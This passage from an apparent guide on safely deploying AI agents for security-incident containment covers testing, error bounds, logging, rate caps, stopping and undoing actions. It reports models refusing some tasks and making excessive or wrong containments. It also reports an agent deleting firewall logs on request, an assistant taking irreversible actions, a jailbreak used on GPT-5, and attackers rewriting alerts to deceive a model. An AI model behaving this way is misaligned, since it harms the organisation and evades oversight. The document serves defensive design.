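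A company can also avoid most plan checking by not letting the model plan. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, use fixed rules to set each alert's severity and choose its playbook. A local model then explains the alert and suggests how to investigate it, but can't change either decision. High-risk alerts can go straight to containment if the policy allows, medium-risk alerts wait for approval, and low-risk alerts go on a watchlist. The rules chose the intended route in all 30 test cases at the boundaries between levels. This confirms the code matches its specification, but the alerts were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether the specification would suit real incidents.

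### What fixed rules can't judge

A plan can follow every rule and still respond to an attack that never happened. If an agent mistakes the nightly backup for data theft, it might propose to collect evidence, ask for approval and isolate the backup server. The verifier accepts this plan because the steps are in the right order and include approval, but it cannot check whether the agent read the alert correctly.

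SOCpilot's results are weak evidence of this problem. The models proposed isolation in 94 percent of the plans for incidents where analysts had isolated a host, and in 35 of the 36 plans for incidents where they hadn't. Nine incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and the analysts may sometimes have been wrong. But the models showed no sign of distinguishing the two groups, and the approval rule removed the extra isolations only because the scoring already included the analysts' decisions.

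Fixed rules also miss mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for. In 191 incidents where analysts reset administrator credentials, the models left this step out of about two-thirds of their plans. The policy didn't require the reset, so the verifier didn't add it. An intruder with a stolen administrator password might have kept access under a fully compliant plan.

Even a good rule depends on accurate records. Wu and Gong built a system called Sentinel that applies each proposed action to a copy of the organisation's records, then tests seven rules on the result. With complete records, it caught 267 of 304 violations and raised five false alarms. In a separate test, Sentinel caught every violation at first, but only about 80 percent after the researchers deleted a random fifth of the people and documents from its records, and 52 percent after they deleted half. Removing just one frequently used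 contact lowered the share of violations caught by 23 percentage points.

A SOC has the same problem if its rule protects production servers but its asset register doesn't list one of them. It makes sense to complete the records for sign-in, payroll and backup systems before those for spare laptops. Sentinel can also return "clarify" when a fact is missing. A SOC's verifier should likewise send such cases to an analyst, though this won't help if a record exists but is wrong.

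Some researchers test what a plan would do instead of whether it follows policy. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) runs proposed recovery actions and commands in a digital twin, a working copy of the network. This could reveal that restoring a server also stops the invoicing software, if the copy includes that dependency. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) checks a model's proposed actions against the system's constraints and predictions of their effects. If the actions aren't consistent enough with these, the system sets them aside and gathers outside feedback, for instance from a digital twin. Neither approach replaces policy rules, because an action can work in the copy and still need a manager's approval.

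Checking a plan helps only if the system carries out that plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes code that matches an agent's declared steps with its actual ones. The code allows extra actions between the declared steps. That is reasonable for studying agents but too loose for containment, where one extra isolation could shut down a business. A SOC should have ordinary code run the approved steps and refuse any others. Facts may also change between the check and the action, so Huynh and colleagues check their list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again immediately before the firewall acts.

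### Machine-readable playbooks

If an agent's plan contains only the instruction "run the compromised-mailbox playbook", the verifier has to look up the playbook's five steps before it can check them. That is difficult when the playbook is a Word document. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reports that most playbooks are still written in prose and kept in documents, PDFs or internal wikis, which software can't run or check for compliance.

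CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a standard format for security playbooks. The standards body OASIS published version 2.0 in November 2023. According to OASIS's *Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations (CACAO) for Cyber Security TC*, the format lets organisations write playbooks that machines can read, sign them digitally and share them across different products. A signature can show that nobody has changed a playbook since a reviewer signed it, but the reviewer may have been wrong to approve it.

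Ordinary code can check a CACAO playbook's structure against the schemas collected in Cyentific's *cacao json schemas*, which the company later handed to OASIS. But a playbook can pass this check and still restore a server before collecting evidence. The organization using the playbook still has to write its own policy rules and run them separately.

Branches make those rules harder to check. SOCpilot's verifier takes a simple list of actions, whereas a CACAO playbook can follow different routes depending on the results of earlier steps. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row give 1,024 routes, but a verifier doesn't have to list them all. To test whether evidence collection always comes before restoration, it can delete the evidence step from the playbook's diagram and check whether any route from the start still reaches restoration. Any route that does would allow restoration without collecting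 evidence first. This test can raise a false alarm when two parallel branches join before restoration, so parallel steps need a more careful one.

Converting old playbooks by hand takes time, so researchers have tried using language models. *From Legacy to Standard* (2025) reduced syntax errors by 84 percent with GPT-4o and detailed prompts. The order and branching of the steps differed slightly from the original, with a normalised difference of 0.15, where zero is a perfect match. A person should compare each converted playbook with the old one, because one misplaced connection could put the restoration step first.

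CACAO also leaves out the product-specific details needed to call a particular firewall or EDR system. *CCR* (2026) proposes a shared registry of these details and uses both ordinary code and a language model to produce 713 entries for the interfaces of eight security products. All 713 had a valid structure, but only 675 produced well-formed requests in a local test. Ordinary code preserved the technical structure more reliably, while the model was more useful for labelling what each action does.

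A company can also turn plans that an agent keeps producing into fixed playbooks. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) proposes doing so after at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, if at least 90 percent of the runs used the same sequence of actions and nobody has recently overruled the agent. In the new playbook, the steps are fixed and the model only interprets or classifies information. Ten runs are not many for a playbook that can isolate servers, since a plan that fails one time in ten has about a 35 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The company should therefore check the new playbook against its policy rules and have a person review it, as it would if an analyst had written it.

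## Testing the system before it may act

Fixed rules can show that a plan follows company policy, but the company has to test whether the agent understands alerts. It can start by replaying closed incidents, then run the agent in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live alerts without carrying them out and comparing them with people's decisions. After that, the company can let the agent take reversible actions on a small group of machines and widen the group if the results remain good.

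### From closed incidents to live machines

The limits in this table are examples. A company should write down its own before testing starts, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad result afterwards.

| Stage | What the company measures | Who judges | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay closed incidents | Wrong, missing and excessive requests | Two analysts who neither handled the incident nor built the agent | Any request to contain a protected machine, or more errors than the agreed limit |
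| Shadow mode | The same, plus response time on live alerts | A reviewer who compares the agent's decisions with those of the analysts on duty | A kind of mistake that the replay didn't reveal |
| Reversible actions on 50 laptops | Disruption to users, and whether each undo works | The SOC manager, after asking the users | A failed undo, or any action outside the group |
| Wider use, one group or action at a time | The same, separately for each addition | A manager who isn't responsible for the project | An error rate above the limit |

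A failure during replay sends the system back to its builders, since there is no earlier stage.

In a fair replay, the agent sees only what an analyst could have seen at the time. If the accountant's ticket ends with "user confirmed she was travelling", an agent that reads the whole ticket already has the answer. The company should also hold back some incidents, and some whole types of attack, from the people who write the prompts and detection rules. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and found that a detection system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types its builder had used for tuning, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The replay should also include many harmless alerts, such as those triggered by the nightly backup, so that the company can measure how often the agent would contain something legitimate.

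In shadow mode, the agent should have read-only credentials and a containment tool that only records requests. If that tool reports that a laptop is now isolated, the agent's next query will show the laptop still online, and the agent may try a stronger tool, as several models did in Yang and colleagues' tests when a tool failed. The simplest solution is to end each run at the first containment request, though this leaves later steps untested. Analysts should record their own decision before they see the agent's, because otherwise some will just agree with it.

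Neither replay nor shadow mode runs a playbook, so the company should try every playbook on spare machines before the third stage. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested a defensive agent on two cyber ranges, working networks built for attack exercises. They argue that simulations make testing too easy because every action takes effect as requested. On a real network an action may fail, and their agent could detect a failure only from the next round of data.

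Boboila and colleagues distinguish temporary actions, such as isolating a machine, from permanent ones, such as deleting an account. Only temporary actions belong in the third stage. The test should include lifting them, because an attacker who still has a stolen password can return if the company lifts a restriction too early. The agent's credential should cover only the 50 laptops, which should belong to people in several departments. IT staff can fix their own machines, so testing only on theirs would make the disruption look smaller than it is.

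A small group produces few actions. If an agent takes 50 actions a day across 5,000 accounts and machines, a group of 50 will produce about one every two days. The company can run harmless simulated attacks to get more, but this stage mainly tests whether the actions and their undo steps work, and it can't establish a low error rate.

### What to measure

Accuracy is a poor measure when real attacks are rare. The model in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts was right 97 percent of the time. Only 20 of those alerts were real, so an agent that ignored every alert would be right 98 percent of the time.

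*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that finishing a task doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its scope or respected its permissions. A company therefore needs several measures, each with its own denominator.

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong containments | Actions against a legitimate user, machine or service | All containment actions |
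| Missed attacks | Real attacks that the agent neither contained nor passed to a person | All real attacks |
| Actions beyond the request | Steps outside the job the company gave the agent | All runs |
| Wrong targets | Suitable actions aimed at the wrong account or machine | All actions |
| Policy violations | Plans that break a rule, whether or not the verifier caught them | All plans |
| Time to respond | Minutes from the alert until containment takes effect | Attacks contained |

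One mistake can count under several measures. If the agent isolates a healthy server instead of the infected laptop, the mistake counts as a wrong containment and a wrong target, and also as a missed attack if the laptop stays online.

The results also depend on whether the test counts alerts or attacks. In Canale's simulation, Google's Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that stayed open, so these closures hid no attack completely. For response time, the slowest cases matter more than the average. Boboila and colleagues cite an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's entry and the move to a second machine, with a fastest case of 27 seconds.

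*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) shows how badly a combined score can mislead. Barnes tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each, in which an attacker used phishing to steal credentials and then went after data. The models could search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset users. The last column shows the average score, which rewarded correct containment and deducted a limited amount for wrong containment, but nothing for letting the attack continue.

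| Model | Contained something | Contained something wrongly | Share of active runs with a wrong containment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 2.37 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest incidents with a wrong containment and also the lowest score. Barnes concludes that the models can find the real threat but lack restraint, and that Sonnet shows partial restraint. However, Sonnet contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, even though each involved an attack. The differences between models mostly disappear in the fourth column, which leaves out such runs. Sonnet's advantage seems to come mainly from acting less often rather than from choosing better.

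He also measured how often a model checked trusted evidence about a target before taking a containment action against it. Models did so for only 38 to 54 percent of these actions. A SOC could easily add this measure. His error rates are probably higher than a SOC would see on ordinary alerts, because every incident contained planted text and the prompt gave examples of how to use each containment tool.

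### Why past analysts are an imperfect standard

The easiest way to score a replay is to count how often the agent agrees with the analyst who closed the incident. Suppose analysts made the right yes-or-no decision in 95 percent of past cases, and the agent agrees with them in 95 percent. The agent's own accuracy could be anywhere from 90 percent, if it disagreed only where the analysts were right, to 100 percent, if it disagreed only where they were wrong.

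The records don't necessarily show who was right, either. If an analyst dismissed a real intrusion and nobody noticed, the alert looks correctly closed, and an agent that catches the intrusion loses a point. If an analyst isolated a laptop early enough, the attack may have left no proof that the isolation was necessary. The analyst may also have phoned the accountant and never recorded the call.

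Reviewers should therefore judge the disagreements without knowing which decision was the agent's, using later facts such as a user's confirmation or a forensic report. They should also check a random sample of agreements, because the agent and the analyst can make the same mistake. In some cases, nobody will be able to tell whether the agent was right. The company can record these separately and check whether the agent would still pass if all of them counted against it.

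### How current models do on incident work

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as junior analysts. The models used command-line tools to investigate 25 incidents and answer 229 questions about them, such as how the intruder got in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 82 percent of the questions per incident, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 81 percent and fully solved 5. An early mistake often led to wrong answers later. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from network traffic couldn't analyse it.

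The researchers also gave four models 135 network alerts and asked whether each was real. These figures combine their two datasets.

| Model | Real attacks recognised | Harmless alerts recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 | 69% |

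GPT-5 looks like the better choice for an agent that locks accounts by itself, since it raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may suit a SOC where analysts review every warning and mainly fear missing an attack. It missed two fewer attacks than GPT-5, though that difference could be due to chance. The alerts came from public collections of network traffic, so a company's own alerts may be harder.

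Recognising an attack is also easier than dealing with it. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from 10 compromised machines, along with security alerts that covered less than half of the attacker's actions. Each model wrote reports and a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 79 percent for detection and 66 percent for planning, while GPT-5.5 scored 71 and 36 percent. No model handled any machine completely. The usual fault was an unfinished repair, such as killing a malicious process but not replacing the leaked passwords.

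Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.7, graded these reports. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. The test included no healthy machines, so it provides no evidence about whether the models would contain one by mistake.

Models refused tasks in both studies. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to investigate the machine infected by a worm, and Wang and colleagues left that machine out of the model's average. Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to get GPT-5 to process incidents that triggered policy errors. A SOC should count a refusal as a missed attack unless the system passes the alert to a person.

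*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* surveys AI tools that could help police officers in the first hour after a cyberattack. When its researchers asked DeepSeek, in differently worded prompts, whether to turn off a computer that might have ransomware, the model advised turning it off in three of the five published answers and leaving it on in two. The survey describes an immediate shutdown as wrong because it can erase encryption keys and other evidence from memory, although it acknowledges that official guidance conflicts. Five selected answers can't give an error rate, but they are a good reason to replay each incident several times with slightly different wording and to count irreversible mistakes separately from harmless ones.

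There is less evidence about models released since the summer of 2026. Canale tested Gemini 4 as the last step in a system that first sends the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 decided whether analysts saw the other 25, and it hid none. In three new periods, it hid four attacks. The simulated network had unusually complete logs, so these results are probably optimistic.

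### How many clean trials are enough

A result of no errors in 25 cases sounds better than it is. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For Gemini 4's first 25 attacks, the bound is about 12 percent, so the four it hid later shouldn't be very surprising. For GPT-5's 80 harmless alerts, the bound is nearly 4 percent. At that rate, a SOC with 980 harmless alerts and 20 real ones would get more false alarms than real attacks, even though GPT-5 raised no false alarms in the test.

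If an agent completes 200 containment actions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or about five wrong containments a week at 50 actions a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or 60 days at the same pace. If one trial goes wrong, the company needs about 4,750 in total to support the same claim.

Each type of action needs its own trials, because 3,000 correct account locks are little evidence that the agent will isolate servers correctly. If the agent proposes two server isolations a week, 3,000 trials would take nearly 29 years. A company can't realistically prove a very low error rate for such rare actions, which is a good reason to require approval for them.

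### Similar alerts and an attacker's alerts

The calculation assumes that each trial is a fresh chance to make a mistake. If 200 alerts come from 20 phishing campaigns and the agent treats every alert from the same campaign alike, the company really has 20 trials, and the bound is about 15 percent instead of 1.5. Most cases lie somewhere in between. With groups of m alerts and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, a common estimate of the effective number of trials is

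n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, 200 alerts in groups of 10 are equivalent to about 36 effective trials, which gives a bound of roughly 8 percent. The company should therefore count campaigns, machines and weeks as well as alerts. Replaying the same incident 100 times can show how consistent the agent is, but it covers only one incident.

An attacker can also break the assumption that future alerts will resemble the tested ones, by repeatedly sending whatever kind the agent misjudges. Canale let a simulated attacker see a small Gemini model's verdict, rewrite its cover story and try again. Of the attacks that the model would otherwise have reported, the attacker got 22 percent dismissed on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts. In one successful cover story, an engineering team had authorised a debugger for an urgent fix.

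More successful trials on ordinary alerts don't lower the risk that someone will deceive the agent. The company needs a separate test in which people try to do so, and it should report how often they succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Even a good result covers only the methods those people tried.

### Changes that call for a new test

Test results apply to one combination of model, prompt, tools and playbooks. The company should test again after any of these changes:

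- A new model version. In Wang and colleagues' test, Kimi K2.6 detected more than K2.5 but scored 43 percent on repair plans, down from 51.
- A changed prompt. Jajodia and colleagues found that o3-mini didn't call its tools properly until they added a sentence telling it to do so.
- An edited playbook. The agent may make the same choice as before, but the choice now has different effects.
- A new connector, which may give the agent another action or bring in text that an attacker can write.
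- A large change in the business. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one detection system's share of attacks found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62 to 32 percent.

An edited playbook message, a new model version and an added containment action should all be tested first with a replay, which is quick once the company has a set of incidents. If the replay reveals no new problem, the edited message may need only a run on a spare machine. A new model version or an added containment action should go through shadow mode again.

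Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a company can gather. An agent that takes 50 actions a day completes about 1,500 a month, so if the vendor replaces the model monthly, no version will reach 3,000 trials in live use. The company should ask the vendor to keep a version fixed for as long as possible and to announce changes in advance.

### An acceptance checklist

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes another security agent, lists five concerns that security chiefs raise before they authorise one: the cost of false alarms, whether the company can reverse an action, how to test containment safely, audit requirements, and when a person must step in. An outside reviewer could cover these and the test results with the following checks, treating missing evidence as a failure:

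1. The model, prompt, playbooks and connectors in use are the versions the company tested.
2. The test included harmless alerts and types of attack that the builders hadn't used for tuning.
3. The report gives each measure separately, with the number of errors and the number of trials.
4. For every action the agent may take alone, the upper bound on wrong containments is below a limit the company set before the test.
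5. People who didn't build the agent judged its decisions, including a sample of those that matched the analysts'.
6. A separate test shows how often people could deceive the agent after repeated attempts.
7. When the reviewer requests an action on a machine outside the permitted group, the target system refuses it.
8. An action that needs approval doesn't run when the approver stays silent.
9. Staff have undone each kind of action on a live machine and recorded how long recovery took.
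10. A named person can send the system back a stage, and written limits specify when that person must do so.

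## Running the system, stopping it and undoing its actions

An agent that has passed every test will still make mistakes. At 50 containment actions a day, an error rate of 0.1 percent means a wrong containment about every 20 days. The company therefore has to limit the harm from mistakes it failed to prevent.

OWASP recommends logging and rate limits, but warns that they "will not prevent Excessive Agency". Neither control removes any of the agent's abilities. An agent that can isolate the payroll server can still do so with the first action the rate limit allows, and the log will only record it. A rate limit slows the damage, which gives people more time to notice it in the logs, but if nobody is watching them, the same damage just takes longer.

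### What a log entry must hold

After a mistaken containment, an investigator needs to find out which part of the system failed. This fictional entry covers the lock on the accountant's account.

| Field | Example | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert and two lookup results, exactly as the model received them | Whether the evidence was wrong or the model misread it |
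| Model version | The model, prompt and playbook versions | Whether the company had tested this combination |
| Proposed action | Disable the accountant's account | What the model asked for |
| Rule results | Staff account: permitted. Hourly cap: 2 of 5 used | Whether a check failed or nobody had written one |
| Approver | None required for staff accounts | Who allowed the action, or which rule did |
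| Executed command | The request to the identity system and the service account that sent it | Whether the platform did what the model proposed |
| Outcome | Enabled at 02:03, disabled at 02:04 | Whether the action worked, and what an undo should restore |

Running the model again cannot replace these records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, explains that an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical. The SIEM, SOAR platform and EDR system keep separate logs, so all log entries about one action should carry the same reference number.

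The agent shouldn't be able to change its own log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person reviews it. Ordinary code outside the agent can write the entries instead.

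An agent's log contains any text an attacker planted in the agent's input. If the company uses a second model to summarise the log, the same text may deceive that model too.

### Capping the number of actions

Suppose the agent mistakes a routine software update for malware and isolates another laptop every 10 seconds. If nobody notices for 30 minutes, it isolates 180 laptops. With a cap of 5 an hour, it isolates 5 in the first 40 seconds and then has to wait.

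The cap offers less protection if the fault goes unnoticed all night. Over seven hours, the agent would isolate 35 machines with the cap and 2,520 without it. The company should therefore set an alarm to go off at the first refused request. In this example, that request comes 50 seconds after the first isolation, so an analyst on call could learn of the fault within a minute.

A cap of five isolated machines per hour should apply to any 60-minute period. If the count resets on the hour, the agent can isolate five machines at 01:59 and five more at 02:00. The system should count machines rather than tool calls, because one call might isolate a whole office. It should also apply the cap to all agents and playbooks together, because otherwise three agents could isolate 15 machines between them.

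During a real outbreak, the cap delays containment that the company needs. The table compares the faulty decision with an outbreak in which ransomware has infected 60 laptops and the agent correctly identifies all of them.

| Arrangement | Healthy machines isolated in 30 minutes | Time to isolate 60 infected laptops |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 180 | 10 minutes |
| Fixed cap of 5 an hour | 5 | About 11 hours |
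| Same cap, but an analyst can lift it after 15 minutes | 5 if she refuses, 95 if she lifts it by mistake | About 24 minutes |

The fixed cap would probably do even worse than this, because 55 infected laptops would stay connected for the first hour and could infect others. A cap that a person can lift is much better for laptops, provided somebody is on call. But reviewers often approve requests they should refuse, so the analyst should raise the cap by a set amount instead of removing it. For example, she might let the system isolate 60 more laptops over the next half hour, but no servers. A fixed cap makes more sense for servers, where even a few wrong isolations could stop the business.

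An attacker could also use up the cap by triggering five false alerts before the real attack, so manual isolations by analysts shouldn't count towards the cap.

### Stopping the agent and its playbooks

An analyst on duty should be able to stop the agent without waiting for a manager. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports interim advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 20 August. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by cutting off network access and communication with the model's infrastructure.

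Stopping the model prevents new decisions, but it may not stop actions already under way. When the agent starts a playbook, the SOAR platform creates a job and runs its steps under the playbook's own service accounts. The platform can finish that job without the model.

For example, suppose the agent starts 40 playbook runs at 02:00. The platform handles four at a time, and each takes three minutes. If an analyst shuts down the model at 02:06, eight runs have finished and the platform will still run the other 32, finishing at 02:30. Revoking the agent's credentials wouldn't stop them either, because the playbook steps use other accounts.

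A complete stop takes several steps:

1. Disable the agent's identity, revoke its keys and end its open sessions. The NCSC advises organisations to count all of an agent's keys, access grants and signed-in sessions when working out how much damage it could do, so revoking only one of them may not be enough.
2. Pause every queued playbook that the agent started, along with any schedules or automation rules it created.
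3. Decide whether each running playbook should stop or finish. A password reset that stops halfway could leave the user without a working password.
4. Look for commands waiting in other systems. An EDR system might hold an isolation command for a laptop that is switched off, then carry it out the next morning.
5. Give the agent's open alerts to analysts.

Some platforms may not be able to pause one agent's playbooks separately. The team could disable the playbooks' service accounts instead, but analysts may need those accounts to contain a real attack or reverse a mistake. Before an emergency, the company should check whether its platform has this limitation.

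The stop control must also keep working after the agent has disabled a system that the control depends on. If the agent isolates the server that handles sign-ins, analysts may be unable to sign in to the SOAR platform to stop it. Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem when their recovery tool relied on the service they were trying to restore. An emergency account that doesn't use the normal sign-in server would let analysts in. The team can test the whole procedure on spare machines by measuring the time between the order to stop and the last action in any target system.

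### Returning to manual response

Attacks continue after the agent stops. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends testing how defence would continue, and who would take over, if an AI tool failed, was compromised or gave unreliable answers.

The first difficulty may be the number of alerts. If the agent handles 10,000 alerts a month and an analyst needs 10 minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 56 hours a day, enough to occupy seven analysts working full shifts. A company with three analysts has to decide in advance which alerts to review. Alerts about administrator accounts and servers might come first, while reports of ordinary spam wait.

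Staff may also forget how to do work that the agent normally does, and newer analysts may never have learnt it. The company could run one shift a month without the agent and have each analyst isolate and reconnect a spare laptop by hand. Analysts also need a copy of the playbooks that they can read when the SOAR platform is down.

### Undoing actions in a safe order

Reversing everything at once can let an attacker back in or cause new damage. Suppose the "compromised mailbox" playbook has run against the accountant, who phones at eight in the morning to say that she is travelling. The analyst could proceed like this:

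1. Call her back on the number in the company's records, because a thief could also phone and ask for access.
2. Pause the automatic response for her account, so her next sign-in from abroad doesn't start the playbook again.
3. Save any evidence that the later steps might change.
4. Reset her password and then re-enable the account. If someone did steal the password, re-enabling the account first would let him use it again.
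5. Check the laptop for malware and reconnect it.
6. Restore the deleted messages and unblock the domain, if both turn out to be legitimate.
7. Ask her to confirm that everything works, then turn the automatic response back on.

Shared systems need a different recovery order. If the service account for ordering, warehouse and invoicing software is wrongly locked, the team should re-enable the account, reconnect the server and restart the three systems. It can then check which jobs finished before the lock and rerun the ones that failed. Without this check, some customers may receive two invoices.

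An undo should restore the earlier state, which isn't always "enabled" or "connected". Suppose an employee left last month and the company disabled his account. If the agent disables it again by mistake, a script that re-enables every account the agent touched would give him access again. So the log needs to record the state before each action.

The team should also check the 180 isolated machines and reconnect them in groups, because if three of them really are infected, reconnecting all 180 with one command would let the attack spread. In its guidance on cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate accepts automated recovery but wants a person to approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back data. It also suggests comparing restored systems with a known baseline before work resumes.

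### Expiry dates and permanent steps

The system can undo some actions automatically after a set time. A block on an outside address might expire after 24 hours, since the address may soon belong to somebody else. Expiry protects the company from forgotten blocks like those GitHub found on its platform, but an attacker can wait for a block to end. The system should warn an analyst an hour before a block expires so that she can renew it.

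Automatic expiry suits other actions less well. Reconnecting an infected laptop after 24 hours would be dangerous if nobody had cleaned it, so the system should send a reminder and keep the laptop isolated. A locked account could reopen automatically, but only after the user has proved their identity and chosen a new password.

The firewall or another system separate from the agent should run the timer that removes the agent's blocks. If the agent removes its own blocks, stopping it leaves them in place. Halting all playbooks would cause the same problem if a playbook removes the blocks.

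Other actions can't be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. In a SOC, an irreversible action might destroy the only copy of a phishing message or the contents of a computer's memory. The company can sometimes use a reversible action instead, such as quarantining suspicious messages rather than deleting them. Where it can't, the action's reversibility grade is a good reason to require approval.

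### AIR and incident response for agents

Security teams have long used incident response to detect attacks, contain them, recover and prevent a repeat. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies the same cycle to an agent's own mistakes. A developer writes rules that each specify a tool, a description of an incident and a remedy. In one example, the tool runs code, the incident is a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and check for others.

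The system works in four stages:

1. **Detection.** After each call to the specified tool, the agent inspects its environment and recent actions and decides whether the incident has occurred.
2. **Containment.** If it has, the agent follows the written remedy to stop the harm, using its ordinary tools.
3. **Recovery.** The agent restores a safe state and abandons its original task.
4. **A new rule.** The agent writes a guardrail describing the plan that led to the incident. The system checks later plans against it and blocks those that match before any tool runs.

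Xiao and colleagues tested this on three agents, all using GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. These figures are totals across risk categories.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and recovered | Prevented from recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 where this was possible | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
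| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Detection took an average of 7 to 12 seconds, depending on the agent, and containment and recovery took another 11 to 26. When the agents had to work out their own remedies instead of using written ones, the success rate fell from 92 to 81 percent for household tasks and from 98 to 77 percent in the browser. This is a good reason for a SOC to write and test its undo steps in advance.

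The new rules also worked well on repeated tasks. In 100 risky coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third. But each round used the same tasks, and the test didn't include safe tasks that an overly broad rule might block.

Recovery was impossible for most of the coding incidents. Of the 567, 445 were in categories such as deleting or publishing sensitive files, for which Xiao and colleagues considered remediation inapplicable. They attribute some missed detections to the agent failing to produce the intended bug, but their incident count was supposed to exclude such runs, so the misses seem to be real.

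The system raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. With only 50 household trials, the true false alarm rate could still be about 6 percent, and the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 percent longer.

None of the tests involved a security playbook, where mistakes may be much harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues based their rules on the benchmarks' own risk categories, so they knew what kinds of incident to expect. A disabled account looks the same whether the company has locked out an attacker or an employee. The company may not find out that it was an employee until she calls six hours later, long after AIR's check has finished. The agent also judges its own action, so planted text that led it to isolate a server may also lead it to conclude that the isolation was correct.

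To undo its actions, the agent would need permission to reconnect machines and re-enable accounts. An attacker who manipulated the agent could use those permissions to take an infected laptop out of isolation. The agent might also write guardrails that are too broad, such as responding to a mistaken isolation of the backup server with a rule against isolating any server, which would block containment during a real attack. The agent could propose new rules, but a person should review them before they take effect.

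### Who answers for a wrong action

Government cyber agencies agree that people remain accountable for what an agent does. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate assigns accountability for outcomes to "the human cyber defender". The paper is meant for security chiefs and other senior leaders, so "defender" doesn't have to mean the analyst on duty. In the joint guidance, the Directorate and its partners tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. In its interim advice, the NCSC also calls for named responsibility for an agent's operations.

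Who pays for a stopped production line depends on contracts and local law, not on this advice. Within a company, it seems fair to hold responsible whoever could reasonably have prevented the mistake. The log can help establish who that was, as in these examples of a wrongly isolated server.

| What the log shows | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The analyst saw clear evidence of a scheduled backup and approved the isolation anyway | The analyst, unless she had too many requests to read them properly |
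| The rules let the agent isolate servers without approval | The manager who accepted that risk |
| The vendor's product ignored the company's hourly cap | The vendor |
| The customer's records listed the server as a spare laptop | The customer, meaning the company that bought the product |

Often more than one party will be at fault. If a vendor's update turns off an approval requirement without notice, the vendor should be held responsible for the change, and the customer for not rechecking its settings. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error and how they investigate and correct it. A buyer should have the answers written into the contract, along with a right to the logs it would need to prove its case.

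A manager who lets an agent act alone should also be able to explain how that fits official advice, which isn't entirely consistent. The joint guidance restricts agentic AI to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian guidance on cyber defence, from the same month, describes AI running several response playbooks in parallel while people oversee high-impact decisions. It limits autonomous actions to narrow, reversible ones approved in advance, but also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions".

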